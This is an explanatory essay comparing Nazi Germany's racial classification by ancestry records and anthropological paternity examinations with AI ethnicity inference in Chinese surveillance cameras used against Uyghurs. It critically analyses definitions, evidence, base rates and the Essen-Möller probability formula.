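# State Racial Classification in Nazi Germany and Ethnicity Inference by AI: How Far the Comparison Holds

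## How a state sorts people by ethnicity

In state racial classification, officials assign people to racial or ethnic categories that carry legal effects. In Germany between 1933 and 1945, ministries, courts and university institutes sorted people into "Jews", "persons of German blood" and several categories in between. They worked mostly from church and civil records, and in some doubtful cases from body measurements. Machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from large sets of examples, can now estimate a person's ethnicity from a face, a name, family records or speech. Chinese firms have sold some of these systems to police, who use them mainly against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang in north-west China. Whether the German practice is a precedent for such software depends on how each method worked and on what "precedent" means.

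In Nazi Germany, public employees and their wives had to supply a proof of ancestry, the set of birth, baptism and marriage records that a person needed to count as "Aryan". Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, repeated this order in May 1937. The next month, a police official reported his marriage to his superiors, and the papers showed that his wife's father was an illegitimate child, so her proof was missing a grandfather. The historian Eric Ehrenreich, in *The Nazi Ancestral Proof* (2007), found a draft letter asking the Reich Kinship Office, the state office that ruled on disputed descent, for a decision. The police apparently never sent it. On the back, the police chief had typed that nobody was to assume, without proof, that the wife was not of "German or related blood".

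In December 2022 the government of Chengmai County, on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, bought surveillance equipment from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, under a $6 million contract. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports that Uyghur detection was part of one product's "Standard Configuration", based on a copy of the contract obtained by IPVM, a US research firm specialising in surveillance technology. The software had to report whether a person belonged to an ethnic minority. Bitter Winter, a magazine on religious freedom, lists the possible answers as "unknown", "non-minority" and "Uyghur". The software can therefore label people "Uyghur" as they walk past, without their speaking or showing a document.

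### Four steps

Both cases involve the same four steps. Somebody defines a category, and somebody collects evidence about a person, by hand or by machine. The person is then classified as inside or outside the category, and a consequence follows.

Nazi Germany defined who was Jewish by counting grandparents. *In the Interest of the Volk…* (2011), a study of paternity suits in the Munich courts, sets out the rules that followed the Nuremberg Laws, the racial laws of September 1935. Under a decree of that November, a person with at least three "racially full" Jewish grandparents was a Jew, a person with two was generally a "Mischling" ("mixed breed") of the first degree, and a person with one was a Mischling of the second degree. If the police official's wife had three grandparents who were not Jewish, her category depended on the fourth, about whom the file had no information. In China, the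 state already holds an ethnic category for every citizen, a *recorded ethnicity*, and prints it on the identity card. Hikvision's camera software predicts which of these existing categories a person belongs to.

Officials needed a rule for cases where evidence of ancestry was missing. The German Interior Ministry once ruled that an illegitimate child of an unknown father should count as "Aryan", as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Aryan clause to affect illegitimate children*, but practice varied. By the summer of 1934, Ehrenreich writes, the Prussian Interior Ministry presumed that its illegitimate staff of low and middle rank were "Aryan" unless there was direct evidence to the contrary, and presumed the opposite for senior staff. An official explained that the leadership should be as "racially pure" as possible, but that burdensome inquiries would antagonise everybody else.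 When officials did suspect something, they could investigate for years. The Reich Kinship Office opened a file in September 1935 on an 18-year-old from Lüneburg who said his father was an American occupation soldier of German ancestry, and it did not rule until October 1938.

Software also has a rule for doubtful cases, based on a numerical cut-off. A *face classifier*, a model that assigns a face to a category without identifying the person, usually produces a score for each category, and the vendor or buyer sets the cut-off above which a score becomes a label. A lower cut-off flags more people, both correctly and incorrectly. The "unknown" category in the Hainan contract is presumably for faces that score below the cut-off.

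The consequences of a German ruling depended on which offices were told of it. After the Reich Kinship Office issued a "decision on descent", its binding ruling on a person's category, officials informed the Gestapo (the secret police), the draft board, the labour and housing offices, the tax authorities and the local police. One ruling could affect a person's job, home and property. The cameras send alerts and keep records. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*, which reprints an IPVM article of October 2023, describes systems that notify their users, chiefly police, whenever a minority-looking face appears. The New York Times reported in April 2019, in a passage that IPVM quotes, that the technology picked out Uyghurs by appearance and kept searchable records of their movements.

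The steps are worth keeping separate because only the middle two, evidence and decision, can be accurate or inaccurate. The evidence may be false, or the person deciding may misread it. A definition can be arbitrary or unjust, but not inaccurate in this sense. The consequence can ruin a person even when the state has classified them exactly as it intended.

### Evidence from records and from the body

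The usual evidence in Germany was ancestry records, and according to Ehrenreich, the Reich Kinship Office based the vast majority of its rulings on documents. Walter Kunze, a 38-year-old surgeon in Freiberg, Saxony, is a typical case. His form of 15 May 1938 appears in the Leo Baeck Institute's *Pedigree papers*. Kunze had to give personal data back to his grandparents and attach copies from the registry and parish offices. In an advice brochure of the period, translated in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *But Who Are You?*, readers were told to leave gaps in the family table at first and then fill them from guild lists, court files, inheritance tax records, wills and even eulogies.

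People could also falsify records. Helmut Schmidt, who became West German chancellor in 1974, told the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that his father was the illegitimate son of a Jewish banker. *Schmidt's Secret Now Open Book* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that Schmidt and his father had falsified their papers during the Second World War, while Schmidt served in the army. With one Jewish grandparent, Schmidt belonged in the second-degree category, but his papers did not show it.

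The other kind of evidence is the body, or an image of it. In Germany, when a person's papers did not settle the question or somebody doubted them, an office or court could order a *racial opinion*, an anthropologist's written report on the person's descent based on physical traits. A camera system labels a person from the image alone. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reproduces the product listing for one Hikvision camera, which offered "Uyghur" and "Han" (the Chinese majority) as outputs alongside sex, skin colour, glasses, masks, hats and beards. Hikvision was treating ethnicity as a visible attribute like the others on the list. The company later said it had removed the function.

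A legal category does not need a visible sign. Nobody can tell from a stranger's face whether the stranger is married or a citizen of Belgium, but both are definite statuses because a rule ties them to a record. The Nazi category "Jew" worked in much the same way, although the regime described it in terms of blood. A grandparent was legally Jewish if he or she had belonged to a Jewish religious community, and officials used documents to establish that membership. Some criteria did not concern ancestry. A person with two Jewish grandparents was classed as a Jew rather than a Mischling if he or she was married to a Jew or belonged to a Jewish congregation when the laws took effect. Two full sisters could therefore end up in different categories, even if they looked identical. The ministry could also change the boundary by decree. In December 1938 it ruled that the Karaites, who follow the Hebrew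 Bible but reject the rabbinic tradition, were not a "Jewish religious community" under the laws.

The regime's own scientists knew that they had no physical marker for identifying Jews. Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who supported Nazi racial policy, conceded in 1938 that no single known characteristic could identify Jews with certainty, and that every trait of the "German racial groups" also appeared in individual Jews. Blood groups did not help either, because their proportions among Jews and non-Jews in Berlin differed very little, and the small difference contradicted the theory. Verschuer had only average differences, such as a lower frequency of blond hair among Jews. He still demanded that Germany expel its Jews, citing supposed mental traits.

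In *„Jüdische Mischlinge“*, Beate Meyer (2015) calls the Mischlinge a fictive group that existed as a group in the eyes of the persecutors. The classification still had real effects. Meyer opens her book with the novelist Arnold Zweig, who in 1934 imagined a Nazi hand leafing through the civil register and stamping the children of mixed marriages.

### Terms from machine learning

*Ethnicity inference* means estimating a person's ethnicity from other data, such as their face, name, address or voice. *Face recognition* identifies a particular person by matching their face to a stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.

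Journalists often blur facial recognition and ethnicity inference. The New York Times passage refers to facial recognition, but it describes inference. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an IPVM report to the Uyghur Tribunal, uses the term "Uyghur face detection". The distinction matters in practice because recognition can make inference unnecessary. Once police have matched a face to a name, they can look up the person's recorded ethnicity in the register.

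A *training label* is the category attached to an example from which a model learns, such as the "spam" or "not spam" mark that people have put on old emails. Models that classify faces need labeled examples too. IPVM found job advertisements in which Hikvision's Xinjiang research institute sought workers to label image and video samples at an office inside an Armed Police camp in Urumqi. Some of the ads asked for speakers of both Chinese and Uyghur. The labels serve as the correct answers in training, so their source determines what the model learns. If a worker labels faces "Uyghur" by their look, the model learns to reproduce that worker's judgments, and if the labels come from identity cards, it learns to predict what is on the card.

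The spam filter also serves for the three error terms:

- The *base rate* is the share of a group in the population under examination. If five in every hundred incoming messages are spam, the base rate of spam is 5 per cent.
- A *false positive* is a member of the population wrongly assigned to the group, such as a dentist's reminder that lands in the spam folder.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really belong to the group. If the folder holds ten messages and eight are spam, precision is 80 per cent.

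Hikvision's listing advertised accuracy of at least 90 per cent. Draft government guidelines of 2017 had set a threshold of only 70 per cent, according to IPVM. Such figures are hard to interpret because precision, the share of flagged people who are Uyghur, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of Uyghurs among everyone scanned. This is true even if "90 per cent" means that the system flags 90 per cent of Uyghurs and clears 90 per cent of everybody else.

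| Uyghurs among 10,000 people | Accuracy | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 100 | 70% | 70 | 2,970 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 3,500 | 1,500 | 70% |

If the base rate is *b*, and the system flags a share *s* of the group and clears a share *c* of everyone else, its precision is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). The same camera would be right about nine flags in ten in a town where half the people are Uyghur, but only one in twelve where one person in a hundred is. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because a system that never flags anybody is right 99 per cent of the time where one passer-by in a hundred is Uyghur.

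This arithmetic also explains why Verschuer's averages could not identify anyone. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow published a huge survey of German schoolchildren in 1886. According to Ehrenreich's summary, about half of the non-Jewish children had blond hair and blue eyes, compared with a fifth of the Jewish children. Even with a difference that large, in a school of 1,000 pupils, ten of them Jewish, selecting every child without that colouring would pick out eight of the Jewish children and 495 others, a precision of under 2 per cent. A model that combines many weak cues can do better than one that uses hair and eyes alone, but how much better has to be measured.

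### What "precedent" could mean

People who call Nazi racial classification a precedent for camera software that infers ethnicity mean different things by "precedent". None of them mean the legal sense, an earlier ruling that binds later courts.

Some people who make the comparison mean that a classifier infers a person's group from a face by the same method that German anthropologists claimed to use to infer descent from a nose or an iris. Testing this claim requires looking at what each examiner or model measured, what the measurements were compared with, and how often the answer was right.

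The claim might instead be that offices, staff, laws, archives or schools of research passed from one practice to the other. Resemblance between the practices cannot settle whether this happened, because two states can design similar forms independently.

The word may also refer to use, where a state defines an ethnic category and singles out its members for restriction by whatever technique is available. In this sense, the definition and the consequence matter most, and it matters little whether the evidence was a baptismal entry or a video frame.

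None of these claims implies another. Family historians still trace grandparents through parish registers, as Kunze had to, with no intention of persecuting anyone. A police force could single out a minority with a technique that no German office had, and an archive can outlast the regime that filled it and be used by quite different people. Someone who shows that a neural network works nothing like an anthropologist's calipers has answered the claim about method, but the claim about use must still be judged on its own evidence.

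## 1926 to 1938: Physical resemblance becomes court evidence

The racial opinion grew out of the paternity suit. In the early 1920s, Austrian law presumed that any man who had slept with an unmarried mother between 300 and 180 days before the birth was the father. He could rebut this only by proving that he was infertile, that he had a perfect alibi, or that the child's maturity at birth did not fit the dates. Most suits therefore depended on whom the judge believed. Teschler-Nicola (2004) reports in *The Diagnostic Eye* that Anton Rolleder, a district judge in Vienna, complained of more lies and perjury in these suits than in any other field of law.

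Austrian courts received their first blood group report in a paternity suit in 1926. Because blood groups follow known rules of inheritance, an expert could exclude some men with confidence, but a match did not prove paternity because many other men would also match. Otto Reche, who had taken the Vienna chair of anthropology in 1924, called this limitation an "unpleasant procedural defect" and promised that anthropology could prove paternity positively in a large majority of cases.

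Rolleder had already asked Rudolf Martin, an anthropologist in Munich, to write reports on resemblance, but Martin had declined. Reche accepted. He had co-founded the Vienna Society of Racial Hygiene, a eugenics association, and said he had practised comparing relatives for 25 years, in his own family and with the criminal records department of the Vienna police. He carried out his first examination for the court on 9 July 1926.

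### Adding up similarities

Three of Reche's reports from the first half of 1927 survive. He compared mother, child and alleged father on 19 features, including blood group, fingertip ridges, hair and eye colour, and the shape of the head, face, eyes, ears and nose. He measured only the head and face and judged the other shapes by eye. Over the following months he described the traits in finer detail, and by January 1928 Rolleder was praising a 32-page report with "superb photographs".

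Reche called his reasoning "circumstantial evidence". No single similarity proved anything, but many similarities together were supposed to strengthen one another. *Blood Will Tell*, a newspaper report of November 1927, describes how he explained this to an Austrian court. A woman named Rosea had claimed child support from a man named Siegbert, who denied being the father. Reche said that among 60,000 people, 10,000 would have a given head shape, 500 a given nose, 100 a given pair of ears and only 20 a given eye, while no two people would share the lines on all their fingers.

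These figures describe only how rare a match is among strangers. A court also needs to know how often a father matches his own child. On Reche's figures, one person in 120 has a given nose. If just one father in 60 had a nose that close to his child's, a match would only double the odds that the man was the father. The remark about fingers is weaker still, because a father and his child do not have identical fingerprints either.

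Nobody could supply the missing figure, because nobody knew how children inherit the shape of a nose or an ear. Reche also had to compare small children with grown men, and boys with their mothers. Margarete Weninger, an anthropologist who later joined this work in Vienna, wrote in *Anthropologische Beobachtungen an den Kindern einer Inzestverbindung* that facial traits seem to change most when a small child reaches school age and, even more, in puberty. The experts had no definition of "similar", so two of them could disagree about the same pair of ears without either making a mistake. According to Teschler-Nicola, Reche was well aware of the problems with age, sex and heredity but promoted the method to judges and the press anyway.

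Resemblance can be good evidence when the trait is rare and its inheritance is simple. Szilvássy (1976), in *Die erbbiologische Vaterschaftsdiagnose und ihre Leistungsfähigkeit*, a defence of the method by a Viennese practitioner, describes a case from Hanover in the early nineteenth century. Two doctors found that a child and the alleged father both had outgrowths on their fingers and skin joining the second and third toes of each foot. They said this did not prove paternity conclusively but made it highly probable. Few strangers share two such traits, and a parent who has them often passes them on. Reche worked mainly with ordinary noses and ears, which are neither rare nor simply inherited.

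### Objections from the judges and from Weninger

The Austrian Supreme Court accepted the reports in principle, but in 1928 it questioned one in which Reche had concluded that a man was not the father. The judges said that similarity might indicate descent, but asked whether dissimilarity proved the contrary. Reche answered in a letter to Rolleder that descent had to show somewhere in a child's appearance. He argued that many probabilities with no improbability among them amounted to proof, and that many improbabilities amounted to disproof.

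The judges had asked him to justify this assumption. A child may take after the mother. Szilvássy describes a man who denied fathering two children by different women. One child resembled him almost exclusively, and the other only its mother. Szilvássy still concluded, from the ridges of the skin, that the man had fathered both. If he was right, a report based only on the second child's face could have cleared the real father. Reche's remedy was to redraft his reports "in clearer terms" and with more authoritative findings.

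The more damaging objection came from an anthropologist, Josef Weninger, Margarete's husband, who took over the Vienna chair when Reche left for Leipzig in 1927. That November he refused a court's request for a report because he had no reliable data to base one on, and in May 1928 he told a court in Graz that the method had "deficiencies in scientific foundations". The president of the higher provincial court cited his criticism in a decree to judges, and a court of appeal changed a judgment that had relied on one of Reche's reports. Rolleder responded in a 1930 ruling that disputed Weninger's competence in the genetics of paternity but did not provide the missing data.

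Reche kept working for the Austrian courts from Leipzig. Weninger would not lend him rooms, so his assistant examined families in a Viennese photographer's studio. A report cost 700 to 1,000 schillings, while fathers paid 20 to 40 schillings in alimony. By the end of the 1920s the courts were ordering far fewer reports. Teschler-Nicola attributes the decline to the Supreme Court's rulings, hostile press coverage, the awkward arrangements and probably the price.

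### Weninger changes his mind

In April 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the lack of a biological examination in a paternity case was a procedural defect. A judge who left one out risked having the ruling overturned on appeal. The science had hardly advanced since 1928, but Weninger offered his institute's services. In 1932 he set up a working group on genetic biology to write reports for the courts and to find the rules of inheritance those reports depended on.

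*Erbbiologie und “Volkstums”-Forschung am Wiener Anthropologischen Institut* (Teschler-Nicola, 2018) describes how the group divided the examination of the body among its members. Josef Weninger took the eyes, his wife Margarete the skin ridges and Eberhard Geyer the ears, while others covered the hands, the hair and the measurements. Each wrote a section of the court report without consulting the others, and the group then combined the sections into a joint verdict. This was a sensible precaution, since an expert who had already noticed a resemblance in the ears might otherwise see one in the nose too.

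By 1934 the group was comparing 160 details in 13 groups of traits. Geneticists had concluded from experiments that organisms inherit single traits, not whole organs, so Weninger broke each feature into parts. For the eye, he recorded the opening between the lids, the space above the upper lid, the folds, and the colour and structure of the iris. He could compare far more than Reche had, but it was unclear whether each detail was a separate piece of evidence.

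The institute earned money from the reports, delivering over 100 by 1932 and 200 by 1934, and examined up to six cases a week. Weninger spent the income on teaching, photographic equipment and research, which by 1934 included research into whether such reports could work. Hella Pöch, an anthropologist who volunteered at the institute, had foreseen this income in a draft of early 1929, writing that the institute would study how traits change with age and could then sell the results, "even from abroad". In March 1934 Weninger's assistant Albert Harrasser wrote that the institute's growth would be "totally unthinkable" without its court work and the income from it.

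### The Marienfeld survey

The group needed many families with known parents to find out how children inherit a trait. It found them in Marienfeld, a German-speaking village of about 3,000 people in the Banat, in Romania. The village had suggested the study and gave eight researchers board and lodging for two months. The German Research Foundation paid for travel and materials, and the institute brought equipment partly bought with paternity fees.

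In the winter of 1933/34 the team examined 1,081 people from 251 families, about 40 a day. Each person passed through eight stations, where the researchers:

1. took down personal data and family history;
2. photographed the ears in stereo;
3. photographed the hands and feet;
4. photographed the head from three sides;
5. measured the head and body and cut a hair sample;
6. took fingerprints;
7. drew the iris and recorded its colour;
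8. recorded the shape of the nose.

They went home with 10,800 record sheets and 5,770 photographic plates and films.

Weninger mainly wanted rules of inheritance for paternity reports, together with corrections for age and sex. Geyer, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, was more interested in how a German minority abroad preserved itself. Neither got past the early stages. Three years later the group had published little, and Weninger asked the Foundation to pay for a further 779 weeks of work. Eugen Fischer, a leading German anthropologist, supported the application. He valued the material most for deciding descent, including who counted as "Aryan". Kröner (1999), in *Von der Vaterschaftsbestimmung zum Rassegutachten*, describes how German offices were already using such reports for this purpose. Despite Fischer's support, the Foundation gave its final refusal in February 1938. Its file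 on Weninger included a report that he was married to a Jewish woman, and he lost his post later that year because of the marriage.

Part of the material therefore went unused for lack of money, but more money would probably not have produced the rules. Many genes together influence the shape of a nose or an ear, so there was no simple pattern to find in the family tables. The sample was also small for rare traits. A nose shape found in one person in 120 would have appeared in only about nine villagers. In 1942 the group's statistician, Robert Routil, published the most ambitious evaluation. It compared the villagers with more than 160 other European data series and concluded that they had kept the physique of their southern German ancestors, a finding that did not help judges settle disputed parentage.

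### The Essen-Möller formula

By the late 1930s some of the Viennese experts had a method that did not rely on rules of inheritance. Erik Essen-Möller, a lecturer in medical genetics at Lund in Sweden, worked out with a mathematical colleague, Quensel, how to turn resemblance into a probability. He published the theory in 1938, and Geyer wrote a companion article on its practical use.

Gjertson, Brenner and colleagues (2007), in *ISFG*, the recommendations on paternity statistics of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, explain the two quantities in the formula. Take all the pairs of mother and child in a population who have the same traits as the pair in court. *X* is the share of these pairs in which the true father has the same traits as the accused man. *Y* is the share of all men who have those traits. The probability that the accused man is the father is then

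W = X / (X + Y) = 1 / (1 + Y/X).

The smaller *Y/X* is, the stronger the evidence of paternity. A value of 0.5 means that the man's traits are twice as common among the true fathers of such children as among men in general. A value of 1 means that the traits are equally common in both groups, so they are not evidence for or against paternity.

For a gene, both quantities can be calculated. Suppose the mother has the variants C and D, the child B and C, and the accused man A and B. The child must have got B from the father. The accused man passes on B with a probability of 0.5. If B makes up 20 per cent of the variants in the population, a random man passes it on with a probability of 0.2. So *Y/X* is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and *W* is 71 per cent. The probabilities for the shape of a nose can't be calculated this way, so somebody has to count how often fathers and children match in families where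 the father is certain.

Essen-Möller understood this difficulty, and his *Zur Theorie der Ähnlichkeitsdiagnose von Zwillingen* (1938) considers a similar problem with twins. Researchers were classing twins as identical because they looked more alike than fraternal twins, and as fraternal because they looked less alike than identical twins. He wrote that using more traits reduced the error but left the reasoning circular. Researchers first had to study pairs whose type they knew from other evidence, such as a difference in sex or blood group, and had to do so separately in every anthropologically distinct region. For paternity, the equivalent would be a large set of families whose fathers were known with certainty, from the same population as the people in court.

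To combine several traits, the expert multiplies their values of *Y/X*. For three traits with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.24 and *W* is 1/1.24, or 0.81. The multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent. If the three are really one trait, such as three measurements that all depend on the length of the nose, only the first value counts, and *W* falls to 0.67.

The formula also implicitly assumes that, before the expert looks at anybody's face, the accused man is as likely as not to be the father. It is the formula for precision from the previous section with the base rate fixed at one half. The mathematician Peter Ihm showed 23 years later that, under this assumption, the formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the general rule for updating a probability on new evidence. For another starting probability *p*, the expert multiplies *Y/X* by (1 − *p*)/*p*. If other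 evidence gives the man only a 10 per cent chance of being the father, the 0.24 becomes 2.16, and *W* is 0.32.

| Assumption about the traits | Starting probability | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent traits | 50% | 0.81 |
| Really one trait | 50% | 0.67 |
| Three independent traits | 10% | 0.32 |
| Really one trait | 10% | 0.18 |

The same three observations can thus give anything from 18 to 81 per cent, depending on assumptions that a judge reading only the final figure would not see. A list of 160 details makes it harder to treat the traits as independent. If an expert divides an ear into ten details, each with a *Y/X* of 0.8, the formula gives 90 per cent. If those details reflect only two independent traits, the right answer is 61 per cent. The group's practice of writing separate sections kept the examiners independent of each other but did not reduce the dependence between traits.

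Szilvássy reports a case that shows a further limit. A mother named two possible fathers, and blood tests gave one a *W* of 96 per cent and the other 96.5 per cent. Both counted as "paternity very likely" on the experts' verbal scale. Each figure compared one man with a random stranger. If only these two men could be the father and they were equally likely before the tests, their chances after the tests were about 47 and 53 per cent.

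### Why the number won

Geyer presented the formula to the German Society for Racial Research in September 1937. In the discussion, Fischer warned that it was dangerous, and even Reche said he was uneasy about it. Geyer and two colleagues at the institute, Karl Tuppa and Dora Maria Koenner, still used it. They believed it offered the positive proof of paternity that blood groups could not give, and it worked with common traits as well as rare ones. Critics continued to challenge it, including Routil in 1943 and Margarete Weninger in 1949.

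Another reason for the formula's success, according to Teschler-Nicola, is that judges preferred an exact figure to ambiguous wording. Reche had offered the courts "probabilities" and "major probabilities", and the Supreme Court had criticised his conclusions in detail. A judge could write 81 per cent into a ruling, whereas disputing that figure meant asking how many fathers the expert had counted and whether the earlobe varied independently of the rest of the ear. Hummel (1986), in *The Essen-Möller Method*, still recommended the formula, partly on the grounds that lawyers know probabilities from daily life and find likelihood ratios "rather esoteric".

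Hummel, a blood group expert in Freiburg, also defended the fixed starting point of one half. He wrote that Essen-Möller had chosen it to avoid prejudice and treat everybody equally before the law. That is a reasonable aim, since an anthropologist should not rate a man a less likely father because of the mother's reputation, but an equal starting point does not make the result correct. Hummel added that *W* matches the share of true fathers in comparable cases only if half of the men who come before the court are fathers and the expert has suitable frequencies. He thought the starting point could be wrong where the mother had had several partners, and he advised courts to demand a *W* of at least 99.73 per cent in such cases.

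The formula itself remained in use. In a 1966 survey of German blood-group experts, 80 per cent of those who replied used it, and in another about 19 years later, 98.5 per cent did. These experts knew the rules of inheritance for blood groups, and laboratories now apply the same ratio of *X* to *Y* to DNA. Courts also continued to use judgement by eye for decades. Szilvássy maintained in 1976 that an examination of about 500 traits led to a conclusive result in nearly all cases, and illustrated this with selected examples from his own practice.

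One of Reche's late conclusions was checked independently. In 1959 a German court asked him to examine Anna Anderson, who claimed to be Anastasia, the youngest daughter of the last Russian tsar. He concluded that she was either Anastasia or Anastasia's identical twin. After Anderson's death, DNA tests showed that she was neither.

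## 1933 to 1945: Proof of ancestry and the Reich Kinship Office

Weninger's institute in Vienna could examine only a few families a week. From 1933 the German government wanted to know the descent of all its officials, and within a few years it wanted to know the descent of almost every adult in the country. No institute could have measured and photographed that many people, so the government relied on the records of births, baptisms and marriages that parishes and registry offices had kept for generations.

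### From one Jewish grandparent to three

On 7 April 1933 the government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were not of "Aryan" descent. A regulation issued four days later defined a "non-Aryan" as anyone with even one "non-Aryan" parent or grandparent, especially a Jewish one. According to *From hobby to necessity* (Baruah-Young, 2014), a doctoral thesis on genealogy in the Third Reich, war veterans could keep their posts, at least for a while. Doctors, lawyers, tax advisers, editors and students soon had to prove their descent too.

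Under the decree of November 1935, the number of Jewish grandparents mattered as well:

| Jewish grandparents | Civil service rule, April 1933 | Decree of November 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four | "Non-Aryan" | Jew |
| Two | "Non-Aryan" | Mischling of the first degree, or Jew if married to a Jew or a member of a Jewish congregation |
| One | "Non-Aryan" | Mischling of the second degree |
| None | "Aryan" | "Of German or related blood" |

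Officials kept the older rule. Ehrenreich's list of standard wordings for rulings includes "second-degree Mischling and non-Aryan". The new distinctions still made a great difference. Under the military law, for instance, a Jew could not serve, while a Mischling could serve but not command.

Officials who counted Jewish grandparents also had to decide whether each grandparent was Jewish. Under the 1935 decree, a grandparent who had belonged to a Jewish congregation counted as Jewish, whatever the family said about its ancestry. Under the civil service and military rules, membership only created a presumption, which the grandchild could try to refute. Walter Jellinek, a law professor in Heidelberg, tried to do so. His grandfather had been a leader of Vienna's Jewish community, but Jellinek called him an "Aryan" whose Protestant forebears in Bohemia had converted to Judaism in the eighteenth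 century. The Reich Kinship Office did not believe him. The Interior Ministry nevertheless let him travel to Vienna, Prague and elsewhere until 1941 to look for proof, at his own expense and with a genealogist the office had chosen. The office eventually ruled that he was a Jew, but he had gained enough time to survive.

A baptised grandparent did not settle the matter either, since that grandparent's own parents might have been Jewish. An official who checked those parents found another entry about religion. The Nazi party had its political leaders trace every line to 1800. It chose that year because Jewish emancipation began soon afterwards and marriages between Jews and Christians became more common, so it was in effect assuming that religion and descent had coincided until then. Apart from the physical examinations that institutes carried out in a few doubtful cases, officials had little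 evidence of descent other than records of religion.

For people with two Jewish grandparents, membership of a Jewish congregation could decide the category, but membership was sometimes hard to establish. Friedrich Knost, who worked at the office, wrote that the office went by outward signs, such as a name on a synagogue's list or payment of the community's tax without protest, and disregarded a person's inner attitude to Judaism. Its rulings were less consistent. One Berlin housewife had paid Protestant church tax for ten years, but the office classed her as a Jew because residents' registers still showed some Jewish affiliation. Another had never formally left the congregation, but the office decided that she did not belong to it, partly because she said she did not feel Jewish.

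### Ten records

A clerk born in 1905 who wanted a post in a town hall needed, in principle, ten records. Seven were birth or baptism records: his own, his parents' and his four grandparents'. The other three were the marriage records of his parents and of each pair of grandparents, which linked the generations. A death certificate could replace a missing birth record.

Germany had introduced civil registration nationally only in the mid-1870s. Registry offices therefore had records of the clerk and probably his parents, but his grandparents, born around 1850, were in church books. Most of the roughly 20,400 Protestant and 9,900 Catholic parishes kept such books. A baptismal entry showed both who the child's parents were and which religion they had chosen for the child.

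German records made tracing ancestry fairly easy. A birth entry usually gave the place and date of the parents' marriage, and a marriage entry gave the birthplaces of the couple's parents, so a researcher could work backwards from one record to the next. In a letter to The Times of London in August 1940, quoted by Baruah-Young, a correspondent complained that English registers lacked these cross-references.

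The clerk then had to write to each office. In July 1936 the party newspaper, the Völkischer Beobachter, advised readers to keep such letters short, to give names and exact dates, and to be patient. A reply normally took four to six weeks. Catholic entries were in Latin until the late nineteenth century, and many people could not read the old German handwriting in the Lutheran books, so the clergy often had to do the searching. At first they had to do it for free, but after they complained, the government let them charge 60 pfennigs per extract from April 1935, or six marks for all ten. A professional genealogist might charge 200 marks to assemble the set, about a month's wage for a junior office worker.

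Employers, registrars and party offices each wanted to see the papers. To spare people the repetition, the registrars' federation developed a family passport (Ahnenpass), a booklet with a space for each ancestor. The holder filled it in and took it to a registrar or parish office, where an official compared each entry with the original record and stamped it. A stamp cost ten pfennigs if the entry was already complete and correct, and sixty if the official had to write it. Officials crossed out unused spaces so that nobody could add an ancestor later. The stamped booklet counted as proof by itself.

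At least 17 firms published family passports. In 1941 one of them told the Reich Kinship Office that 40,000 copies would last it about four weeks. Ehrenreich extrapolates from the firm's letters that it alone sold more than 2.2 million a year, but 40,000 every four weeks is about 520,000 a year. His conclusion that total sales ran into the millions is still very likely right.

In the last step, the employer or institution checked the evidence. Applicants to the University of Berlin gave their parents' and grandparents' religion on a printed form and attached the certificates. The student directorate then looked for grounds for suspicion, such as a Jewish-sounding surname, which could lead to a demand for papers on the great-grandparents. Married applicants had to go through the same process for their spouses.

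Most people probably never assembled all ten records. A 1936 genealogical handbook described a person's religion and own declaration as still the main form of proof. Couples who wanted to marry brought their own and their parents' birth certificates and swore to their grandparents' race and religion as far as they knew it. By 1939 public employees outside the higher civil service could simply swear that they knew of no evidence that they might be Jewish. Such shortcuts were almost unavoidable because so many people needed proof. About 4.8 million couples married between 1936 and 1943, and the army had drafted some 12.4 million men by May 1944. Officials let almost everybody through and stopped those with a suspicious name, an unknown father or missing papers.

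### A doubtful case

Some of the people whom officials stopped ended up at the Reich Kinship Office. According to *Reichssippenamt*, the German federal archive's guide to the office's papers, the Interior Ministry created the office on 18 April 1933, eleven days after the civil service law. Its first head, Achim Gercke, already ran the Nazi party's own bureau for checking descent. He lost both posts in March 1935 after the Gestapo accused him of homosexuality. Kurt Mayer, an SS officer, succeeded him and stayed until the end of the war. The office remained small, with 64 employees in December 1934 and a peak of 142 in April 1939, of whom 67 examined proofs of ancestry.

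Ordinary people were not supposed to apply themselves. An employer, court, adoption or naturalisation authority, army office or party body referred the case, and from October 1934 it could do so only if it had a well-founded doubt. The office still could not keep up. Between May 1933 and March 1935 it received 12,579 applications and investigated 9,762 of them in depth. Gercke estimated that each investigation needed ten to forty documents. In March 1936 Mayer told a meeting of registrars that the office was receiving 2,200 requests a month. According to a report from the same year, 13 employees had 5,172 open files, nearly 400 each.

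On 6 July 1936 the Interior Ministry restricted referrals further, telling authorities to consult the office only if justified doubts remained after they had tried every other means of checking. In naturalisation cases they were to ask only if the application was worth pursuing. The order left personnel clerks and registrars all over the country to make the first judgement about whose ancestry was doubtful.

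From November 1936 to May 1937, the office investigated the ancestry of a well-known sculptor's wife. It sought documents from four Berlin registry offices, the city's courts and archive, a cemetery, the Prussian state archive, the registry office and police in Erfurt, seven parishes, a diocesan archive, the central archive of German Jews and the Jewish congregation in Breslau. The investigation was more thorough than usual, but not exceptional.

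If the records ran out, the office relied on presumptions. It treated a child born in marriage as the husband's, and a man who had acknowledged a child or paid for its upkeep as the father. If the father was unknown, it generally presumed that he was "Aryan" if the mother was "Aryan" and Jewish if she was Jewish. Because of these rules, the most common defence was that the Jewish man in the records was not the real father. The sculptor's wife also claimed this, but the office did not accept it and classed her as a Mischling of the first degree.

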